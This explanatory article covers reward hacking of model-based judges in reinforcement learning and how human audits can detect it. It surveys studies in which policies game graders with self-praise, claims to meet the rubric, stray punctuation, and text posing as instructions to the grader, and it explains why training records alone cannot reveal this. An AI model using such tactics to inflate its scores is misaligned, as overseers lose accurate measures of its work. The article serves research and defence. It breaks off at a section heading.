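# Using Human Audits to Detect Reward Hacking of Model-Based Judges in Reinforcement Learning

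## Model-based judges and what it means to exploit one

Developers often finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For many tasks, a second model, the judge, assigns the score. Judges make mistakes, and the model in training (the policy) can raise its score by learning what the judge wrongly accepts, without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the judge. One way to detect it is a human audit. People whose ratings were not used in the training run rate a sample of the trained policy's outputs, and the developer compares their ratings with the judge's scores.

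### How a policy learns from a judge

A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in that work, and the judge scores each. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

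Each update to the policy makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one prompt, and the judge gives two a 1 and six a 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training repeats this over thousands of prompts. Many developers add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

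Only the judge's scores enter this calculation. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it receives the same +1.73 as the correct one, and the policy becomes more likely to write something like it again. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### Reward models, prompted judges and rubric graders

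The classic judge is the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Typically, an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to score each answer so that the difference between the scores predicts the annotator's choice. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that annotators prefer answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Humans therefore give their judgements before reinforcement learning starts, and the reward model extrapolates from them to outputs that nobody has rated.

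A prompted judge needs no preference data. The developer writes grading instructions for an existing language model and uses its verdict as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge a stronger policy's solutions to mathematics problems. They sampled the judge eight times per solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. If a reference answer exists, the developer can show it to the judge, which then serves as a model-based verifier. This avoids the errors that simple string matching may make, such as marking "0.5" wrong when the reference answer is "1/2".

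A rubric grader is usually a prompted judge with a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a rubric from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advice to text less and call more. It loses 5 for failing to recommend professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the sum of the weights marked true divided by the sum of the positive weights. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that gave good posture advice but didn't mention texting or professional help would score (9 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.27.

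Developers use judges because much of what they want from a model, such as correct medical advice or a correct research summary, has no answer key. People could in principle rate every output, but training produces far too many. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, or 76,800 outputs in one modest run. At two minutes each, a single rater would need 2,560 hours, and the study had 36 main runs. Length is another obstacle, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on the DeepMind experiments.

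Cost also rules out many of the better judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for the training reward and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, only for a check every 20 steps. The reward therefore often comes from a cheap model, and the developer may already know of a more accurate one.

### Judge reward, true quality and the gap between them

The judge reward is the score the judge gives, which training maximises. True quality is what the developer wants from an output, and the judge reward only approximates it. The developer has to decide what true quality includes. For example, Gupta and Joshi describe a correct answer reached through flawed steps, which is a success if only the answer matters but an error if the reasoning has to be valid.

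A false acceptance is a bad output that the judge credits. In a simple example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the policy worked through a word problem about counting pictures in fluent steps but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. The false-acceptance rate, usually called the false-positive rate in the literature, is the share of bad outputs that the judge credits. It can vary enormously for the same judge depending on the kind of bad output. One verifier that Lyu and colleagues tested graded the policy's ordinary answers with about 98% accuracy, yet it accepted a lone "{" as a correct solution on 63% of problems.

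Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into parts:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the score that depends on features of the output which the judge favours or disfavours for no good reason, such as length, flattery or a tidy format. Noise is the part that varies at random. Over many outputs the noise roughly averages out, so the change between two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) is simpler:

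gain in judge reward = gain in true quality + growth in bias

They define reward hacking as growth in the average bias term while average true quality stalls or falls. This definition leaves out the mixed case where both terms grow. In that case, the policy is improving, but the judge reward already overstates the improvement.

Other researchers define hacking by its symptoms. Kenton and colleagues check whether the judge's verdicts become less correlated with the correctness of the answers. Yang and colleagues check whether the training judge's score keeps rising after a stronger judge's score has started to fall. Both definitions, like the decomposition, require a measure of quality that does not come from the training judge.

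Suppose, for example, that a judge adds 0.4 to the score of any answer that praises its own correctness. Few answers do this at the start of training. The policy improves for a while, and later learns to include such praise.

| Training step | Answers that praise themselves | True quality | Bias (0.4 × share) | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
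| 600 | 80% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The judge reward rises throughout. Up to step 200, most of the rise reflects real improvement, which makes this the mixed case. Between steps 200 and 600, the judge reward rises another 0.09 while true quality falls by 0.15, which is reward hacking. A developer who saw only the judge reward would pick the checkpoint at step 600, although its answers are worse than the untrained policy's.

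Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately created nearly this situation. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected self-praise, and trained a small policy on health conversations. The policy began to exploit the bonus around step 460. Its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 afterwards, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

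The behaviour also arises without anyone planting it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote verbose self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges, and Wang, Shi and colleagues measured the effect in one of their own baseline runs. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, the policy wrote that the derivation was present and that "The response meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of outputs. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged outputs, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the supporting text. The average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, though the lower figure is still a model's estimate. The stricter instructions alone probably don't explain the drop, because the same procedure barely changed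 the scores of a policy that had started from a different kind of pre-training on the task (0.894 to 0.889).

### Random error, existing bias and amplified bias

When a person and a judge disagree about an output, the cause may be random error, a bias the judge had before training, or a bias that training has amplified. Only the last is reward hacking, and one output is not enough to tell which it is. The judge that accepted 31 in place of 41 might have made a random error, might always have been lenient towards fluent arithmetic, or might have been judging a policy that had learned to write fluently without taking care over the addition.

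*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on anything else about the prompt or output. Its rates stay constant through training because the policy cannot influence them. Such noise mainly weakens the reward signal. If a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones at random, the average difference in reward between a good and a bad answer is 70% of what a perfect judge would give. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, moderate noise slowed learning but changed the final result little. However, Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a Llama model's training collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped.

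A bias can exist before training and remain unchanged during it. The simplest example is a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount. Yang and colleagues observe that a constant bias shifts the whole curve of scores and cannot make one judge's curve fall while another's rises. To account for existing errors, Lyu and colleagues treated a pattern as exploited only when its share of wrong but accepted outputs had risen at least five percentage points above its level at step 0, at two evaluations in a row. A judge's preference for a particular feature may also go unexploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases, and the policy never exploited two of them, possibly because it so rarely produced the favoured feature in those tasks.

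Reward models can pick up such biases from their annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, to the preference data rather than to a fault in how the reward model learns from that data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shares the premise that a reward model can absorb its annotators' bias and that optimisation then amplifies it.

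Amplification needs no change in the judge. In the worked example the judge added 0.4 for self-praise at every step, and the bias term grew sixteenfold because the policy praised itself more often. Egashira and colleagues show the same process in a controlled form. They trained models on decimal sums with a checker that accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, and accuracy levelled off below what an error-free checker achieved. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's rule was equally crude in both runs. The difference lay in the behaviour that came along with the word, which is hard to foresee from the rule itself. (The conditions under which a policy finds and spreads such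 a behaviour are the subject of the next section.)

Hacking is a change over the course of training, so the audit has to measure how much of the gain in judge reward independent people also see. If people and judge use the same scale, this share is the gain in human ratings divided by the gain in judge reward. In the worked example, accurate raters would confirm 0.10 of the 0.16 gained by step 200, or a little over 60%. By step 600, the judge reward has gained 0.25, but the raters would report a loss of 0.05.

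Judge exploitation can be just as severe in real training runs. Yang and colleagues found that the stronger judge's score for a medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two outside model judges that saw the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The trained model also lost under a judge from the training judge's model family, but by a smaller margin. Human auditors probably need to be similarly independent of the reward. Annotators whose preferences trained a reward model may favor the same qualities in an audit that they taught the model to reward.

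## How training finds a judge's errors and why its scores do not show it

### True quality rises, then falls

Measuring how far a policy's true quality falls behind its reward takes many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of the human raters. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, defined true quality and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, as a developer would train one on human preferences. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked how both those models and the gold model scored them.

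They plotted the scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, which they measured by KL divergence. For a given prompt:

KL divergence = average of log(probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the starting policy)

The divergence is an average over the answers that the new policy writes, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. If a policy now writes only answers that used to make up a tenth of its output, in the same proportions as before, each of those answers has become ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

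The researchers optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, has it write n answers, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This also moves the distribution of answers, by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's score is 0, the gold reward followed these curves:

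best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data. Roughly, α measures how fast the policy improves at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The smaller reward model's own score kept rising well past the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

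Random error in the reward model would not normally produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of quality and either normally distributed or small, the gold reward still rises, though more slowly than the score, because choosing high-scoring answers selects partly for luck. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

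Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but a penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, did not. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also not much use for detecting when the gold reward has peaked. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same point on the curve, so the peak does not occur at a fixed number of nats. The researchers could locate it only because they had the gold scores.

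These experiments are old, and the gold standard was itself a model, so the curves leave out any error that arises when raters' labels don't match what people want. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the formulas might not hold for stronger policies.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 work had left unclear. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, they find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

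√(the smaller of log M and K)

While K is below log M, moving further from the starting policy improves its answers. Beyond that, the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better answers, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model. The mathematics is the same as for picking the highest of many random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of 2M draws is no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000.

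Extra preference data therefore postpones the peak, but even a small delay takes much more data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square-root-of-log formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels had no noise. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled answers. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or collect human preferences.

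### Which error the policy finds first

The curves describe the total damage and leave open how a policy arrives at one particular error. Training can only reinforce what the policy writes, so a flaw in the judge does no harm until the policy produces an output that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues turned this into a quantity that a developer can calculate before training:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

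Multiplying exposure by the number of outputs per training step gives the expected number of rewarded outputs of a given kind per step at the start of training. In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's outputs authoritatively asserted that the answer was correct, and the judge accepted 61% of them. Another 0.59% claimed correctness by pointing to an unspecified proof, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 outputs per step, the expected numbers of rewarded outputs were 3.3 of the first kind and 1.4 of the second. The policy exploited the first kind first, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

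The study covered 14 patterns, including stray punctuation, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and text posing as an instruction to the grader. It used seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers first submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems and counted how often each judge accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 outputs from each starting policy at each level of difficulty and counted how often the policy wrote each pattern. They multiplied the two rates and recorded the product as a prediction before training the policy with GRPO, using the judge as the sole reward. A rule-based answer checker, which had no influence on training, recorded which of the accepted outputs were wrong.

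The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is a pattern's frequency multiplied by its false-acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6 runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 runs it ranked highest on neither measure. Exposure also predicted how soon exploitation began, and doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. No pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92 rewarded outputs per step came to be exploited in these runs.

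A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. The verifier that so often accepted a lone "{" graded ordinary answers more accurately than the model its developers built it from. The original model scored 93.3% (averaged over correct and wrong answers) and accepted the "{" on only 13% of problems. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

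The policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in which set of prompts they used, 7 showed exploitation on the hard prompts and none on the easy ones. GRPO's advantage calculation helps to explain this, because it gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge accepts few others for the same prompt. An accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 when the judge accepts two of eight answers, but only +0.58 when it accepts six. In the study, an accepted exploit on a hard prompt had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy prompt. The two sets of prompts also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

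The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to introduce the patterns into the policy themselves. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original policy showed any of the 14 patterns, far too few for exploitation to start within 300 steps. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, about a quarter of which they had replaced with examples of the patterns. Three comparison runs without this seeding showed no exploitation.

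Six further runs used only two seeded patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The pairs were chosen so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern, while one of exposure's two factors, taken alone, predicted the other. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. This is good evidence that both factors matter, but weaker evidence about how exploitation begins in an ordinary run, where no patterns are seeded and a larger policy may find a pattern nobody has listed.

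### Errors that travel with good answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately planted flaws in the judge. In their testbed, CHERRL, they gave the judge one of four preferences: for certain words, for a warm closing tone, for a fixed three-part format or for self-praise. They planted each preference in two tasks, instruction following and health conversations, which made eight settings. The self-praise bonus for health conversations was one of these. CHERRL records the bonus separately from the ordinary judge's score, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn it. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature had passed set thresholds.

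The policy never exploited two of the preferences, tone in instruction following and format in health conversations. In the other six settings, hacking began between step 68 and step 478. To explain the spread, the researchers checked whether the feature tended to appear in successful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They expressed the association as an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means there is no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

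| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health conversations | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The likely explanation is exposure. As the policy learns the task, it writes features that tend to accompany good answers more often, and so meets the bonus for them sooner, while it writes features that tend to accompany bad answers less often. But six runs with one small policy are too few to establish this. The two lowest ratios are both for self-praise, so some other property of self-praise could be causing the delay. The order is also not exact at the top of the table.

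If the explanation is right, the features that a policy exploits earliest are those that look most like part of a good answer, such as a friendly closing line. Anyone looking for hacking will find these harder to recognise as faults than self-praise.

Once hacking had begun, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the favoured feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format preference, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring outputs. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Apparently, a policy can be slow to exploit a flaw it has found because the required output is hard to write. For the easy features, a developer who inspects checkpoints 200 steps apart could see almost no sign of the feature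 at one checkpoint and find it well established at the next.

### Why errors at the top of the scale matter most

A judge may err anywhere on its scale, but training does not weight all errors equally. The reason lies in the standard objective, which is to maximise the judge's score minus a penalty of strength λ on KL divergence. The policy that does this best has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(judge score ÷ λ)

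Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this implies for a judge that makes mistakes. They assume that the starting policy's answers are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1. The distance the policy moves then depends only on λ, not on which answers the judge has misplaced. To get the average true quality after training, each answer is weighted by e^(u ÷ λ), where u is its judge score. At λ = 0.1, which puts the policy 1.3 nats from its start, answers from the top tenth of the scale make up 63% of the new policy's output, and answers from the bottom tenth make up less than one in 10,000. The judge's errors on low-scoring answers therefore hardly matter, because the trained policy almost never writes them.

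The same weights can make a rare error dominate. Suppose a judge scores 99% of the starting policy's answers exactly right but gives the top scores to the remaining 1%, which are worthless.

| Distance from start (nats) | Average judge score | Outputs that exploit the error | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 18% | 0.77 |
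| 2.9 | 0.98 | 39% | 0.59 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 63% | 0.36 |

True quality rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, while the judge's score only goes up. In the last row, the policy is worse than before training, even though the judge is right on 99% of the starting policy's answers. The example is idealised, since real training does not reach the optimal policy exactly and real judges make many errors at once, but the exponential weighting does not depend on those details.

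Zhang and colleagues calculate that a judge that ranks the best tenth of answers correctly and misgrades the rest still leads to nearly optimal results once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point. A judge that reverses the order of the best answers looks acceptable at small distances but fails at larger ones.

Rubric graders seem prone to this weakness. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then compared the rubric's scores with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. They agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. A criterion such as naming the likely diagnosis cannot distinguish between two answers that both name it. When the researchers added criteria drawn from comparisons between strong answers, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to as much as 49.2%. Policies trained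 on rubrics refined with several varied pairs of strong answers also improved for longer before they declined. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and made the choices they were checked against, these figures measure agreement between models, and human raters might have judged the answers differently.

### Why the training record cannot settle the question

Besides the average reward, a developer can examine every prompt, output, score and policy update from training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, asked whether all this information together could reveal that a policy is exploiting its judge.

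They study a judge that accepts or rejects each answer. It stays fixed throughout training and never rejects a correct answer, so its only errors are accepting wrong ones. If p is the share of answers the judge accepts, which is also the average reward, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then the share of all answers that are correct is p × (1 − q).

Their Proposition 3.1 states when reward and correctness part ways. The researchers model training as a smooth climb up the reward, without the randomness of real updates. Along that path, the reward rises while correctness falls between some two moments if and only if, at some time,

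p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because a growing share of accepted outputs is wrong. The right side is the correctness gained because the judge accepts more outputs. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60%. If the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 10% to 20%, correct outputs still increase from 45% to 48% of all outputs. If the wrong share rises from 10% to 30% instead, correct outputs fall to 42%, even though the reward curve is the same.

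Correct outputs and wrongly accepted ones earn the same reward, so which kind training favors depends on how the policy's parameters link the different kinds of output. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues work through, with one correct, one wrongly accepted and one rejected answer, whichever accepted answer is already more common increases its lead over the other. An exploit that starts out more common than the correct answer can therefore keep increasing its lead.

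Propositions 4.1 to 4.3 concern what anyone can learn from the training record. The proof compares two worlds that have the same judge, prompts, starting policy and random choices during training. Suppose the judge accepts health advice that recommends a certain neck exercise. In one world the exercise helps, and every answer the judge accepts is good. In the other it does harm, and some accepted answers are bad.

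At the first step, the policy writes the same answer in both worlds. The judge gives it the same score, because the score depends on the judge and the text, not on whether the exercise works. The same score leads to the same update, so the two policies are still identical at the second step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. The two training records therefore contain the same prompts, outputs, scores, gradients and parameters.

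Proposition 4.1 follows because a monitor that uses only the record must give the same result in both worlds. It either raises a false alarm in the first world or misses the bad answers in the second. Making random choices doesn't help, because the monitor's chance of detecting the problem in the second world still equals its chance of a false alarm in the first.

Proposition 4.2 shows that knowing the judge has accepted some wrong answers does not help a monitor find them. For any accepted answer, the same record could arise whether that answer is correct or wrong, with the judge having accepted some wrong answers in either case. The monitor cannot tell the two cases apart from the record, so any rule it uses to label the answer will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

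Proposition 4.3 applies the same argument to attempts to correct the training. Suppose two worlds have the same record, but the accepted answers that are correct in one are wrong in the other. An adjustment that makes wrong answers rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other, and the record does not show which world is real. So no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This includes KL divergence penalties, which are calculated from the policy and not from whether its answers are correct.

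Moya and colleagues also show that a judge can accept nearly all of a policy's answers when almost none are correct. They trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a judge that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits but wrong earlier in the sequence. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the judge accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately made the task exploitable and had shown the model examples of both correct and exploiting answers beforehand, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens.

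Proposition 3.1 assumes that the judge never rejects a correct answer. Real judges reject some, so changes among the rejected outputs can also affect total correctness. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, because allowing false rejections only adds more worlds consistent with the same record. All the results assume a fixed judge and a fixed set of prompts, so they do not cover runs in which developers add tests or change the mix of prompts.

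The most important restriction is that the monitor may use only the record. Most real monitors also know something about the task. Anyone who can add knows that 5, 8 and 28 do not make 31, which rules out every world in which that answer is right. Likewise, a model that reads training logs, such as the agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built for CHERRL, applies its own standard for a good answer. The propositions allow such monitors to succeed, but only through knowledge that the judge's scores do not contain, so their success depends on how good that knowledge is.

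### Where the labels have to come from

To detect reward hacking, a developer therefore needs labels from outside the judge. Asking the same judge again does not provide them. Sampling it repeatedly, as Kenton and colleagues did, leaves its biases in place. A physician who rates the neck advice supplies something new, because the rating separates two worlds that the record could not. Answer keys and other models can also supply outside information, provided they do not share the judge's errors. (Moya and colleagues go further and use such labels to correct the training itself.)

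The labels also have to be for outputs of the trained policy. Developers usually know how accurate their judge is on some collection of existing answers, but that collection may contain almost none of the kinds of outputs the policy learns to produce. In Lyu and colleagues' study, about one output in 9,200 from the original policy showed any of the 14 patterns, so someone who rated 500 of those outputs would have had about a 5% chance of seeing one. After exploitation took hold in the seeded runs, a single pattern could appear in most of the policy's answers to a prompt. The judge had not changed, so its measured accuracy on the old answers would have stayed the same.

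For the same reason, ratings of one checkpoint are weak evidence about a much later one. Exposure predicts only the first pattern that a policy exploits. Once that pattern is common, a second pattern can displace it if the judge accepts the second even more often and the policy still writes it occasionally. This happened in three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, and in one of them the second pattern took hold just 10 steps after the first.

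## Choosing the outputs and running the human ratings

The basic design of a human audit goes back to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies to maximise its score. To find out how far they could optimise against one reward model, they trained a range of policies with different penalties on KL divergence from the starting policy. Penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, and one policy in the comparison reached 250 nats.

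Raters compared each policy's summaries with ones that the posts' own authors had written. Every policy was compared with the same set of summaries, so the win rates were on a common scale. The reward model's scores also predict a win rate, which let the researchers compare predicted with actual preference. Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to the raters. With more optimisation, actual preference fell behind the prediction, and eventually it declined as the scores rose. Gao and colleagues later mapped this pattern using a model in place of the raters.

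The raters came from the same workforce whose choices had trained the reward model, so they were not fully independent of it. The researchers also added comparisons involving some of these policies' summaries to the training data for their next reward model, so those ratings could no longer serve as an independent check on that model.

The same procedure works for any judge. The developer fixes a set of prompts, samples answers from the starting policy and several checkpoints, and collects human ratings without showing raters which model wrote each answer. The judge then scores the same answers, and the developer compares the gain in human ratings with the gain in judge scores.

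Later human checks follow this procedure only in part. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained policies on a reward that combined a judge's rubric scores, its overall score and some automatic checks, then had people compare one policy's answers from before and after training. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a person check a model's labels on coding attempts, some of which involved cheating.

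Two other studies are useful mainly as examples of how to design ratings, since neither trained a language model against a judge. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared image generators trained on a fixed set of preferences. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) trained models on medical exam questions with a rule-based reward.

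| Study | What people rated | Raters | Blinding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 150 pairs of answers, trained against starting policy | 3 non-experts, recruited internally | Models hidden, order random | Majority verdict: 50.7% wins, 40.7% ties and 8.7% losses for the trained policy |
| Jiang and colleagues | 305 coding attempts | 1 person, not an author, with help from a language model | Judge's labels hidden | 97.0% agreement on whether the attempt took a shortcut, 78.5% on the exact category |
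| Han and colleagues | Images for 30 prompts | 1 of the authors | None described | New method generally ahead on visual quality, competitive on text accuracy |
| Bin Tarek and Beheshti | 150 comparisons, trained against untuned model | 15 participants | None described | Trained model's answer chosen more than five times as often |

### Prompts, checkpoints and blinding

The developer should fix the prompts before seeing any results, because choosing them later makes it easy to favour prompts on which the trained policy does well. The prompts should also be absent from training, so that memorised answers don't count as improvement. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of their 123,169 posts, set aside 1,913 of these for choosing between models during development, and excluded those 1,913 from their reported evaluations. Weng and colleagues took their 150 prompts from three public benchmarks,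 after searching about 13,000 training prompts for overlaps with the benchmarks and removing 27. Han and colleagues used the first 30 prompts in their test set. A fixed rule like this prevents cherry-picking, but a random draw is safer in case the file is ordered in some way.

Held-out prompts should still resemble the training prompts. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, so an audit of easy ones would have missed it. Nearly a quarter of Weng and colleagues' training prompts required decisions under incomplete information, but two of their three audit benchmarks test writing. Their raters might not have seen an exploit that appeared only on decision prompts.

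For each prompt, the developer needs an answer from the trained policy and one from the policy on which reinforcement learning began. Without the earlier policy's answer, a low rating could mean that the model was always weak. Bin Tarek and Beheshti compared their trained model with an untuned one, but they had also fine-tuned the trained model on worked examples. Their raters' preference could come from either the fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning.

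Having people rate answers from intermediate checkpoints shows when quality peaked. Weng and colleagues had people rate only the two ends of a run of about 800 steps, so their ratings don't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better still. Generating answers costs little compared with rating them, so a developer can save answers from many checkpoints, have people rate those from the last checkpoint first, and go back to the others if the ratings confirm too little of the gain in the judge's scores. The checkpoints should be close together, since a feature can go from rare to common within 100 steps.

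An audit of the judge should also use the sampling settings from training. During training, a policy normally picks each word with some randomness, and an exploit that appears in a few percent of sampled answers may disappear if the policy always picks the most likely next word. Stiennon and colleagues had every model pick the most likely word in their final evaluations because this produced better summaries, which is sensible for measuring how good a summariser can be.

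Raters who know which answer came from the trained model may favour it, so the developer should remove model names and shuffle the order of the answers. Bin Tarek and Beheshti call the trained model's answer "Response #1" and don't mention shuffling. If participants always saw that answer first, its position may explain part of the large preference for it. Raters should not see the judge's verdict either, which is why Jiang and colleagues hid it.

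Blinding can still fail if the trained policy has a recognisable style. In one of Wang, Shi and colleagues' runs, three-quarters of the policy's answers included a claim to meet the rubric, and raters would soon learn to spot such answers. Mixing in answers from several checkpoints and other models makes the source harder to guess.

### Pairs or single answers

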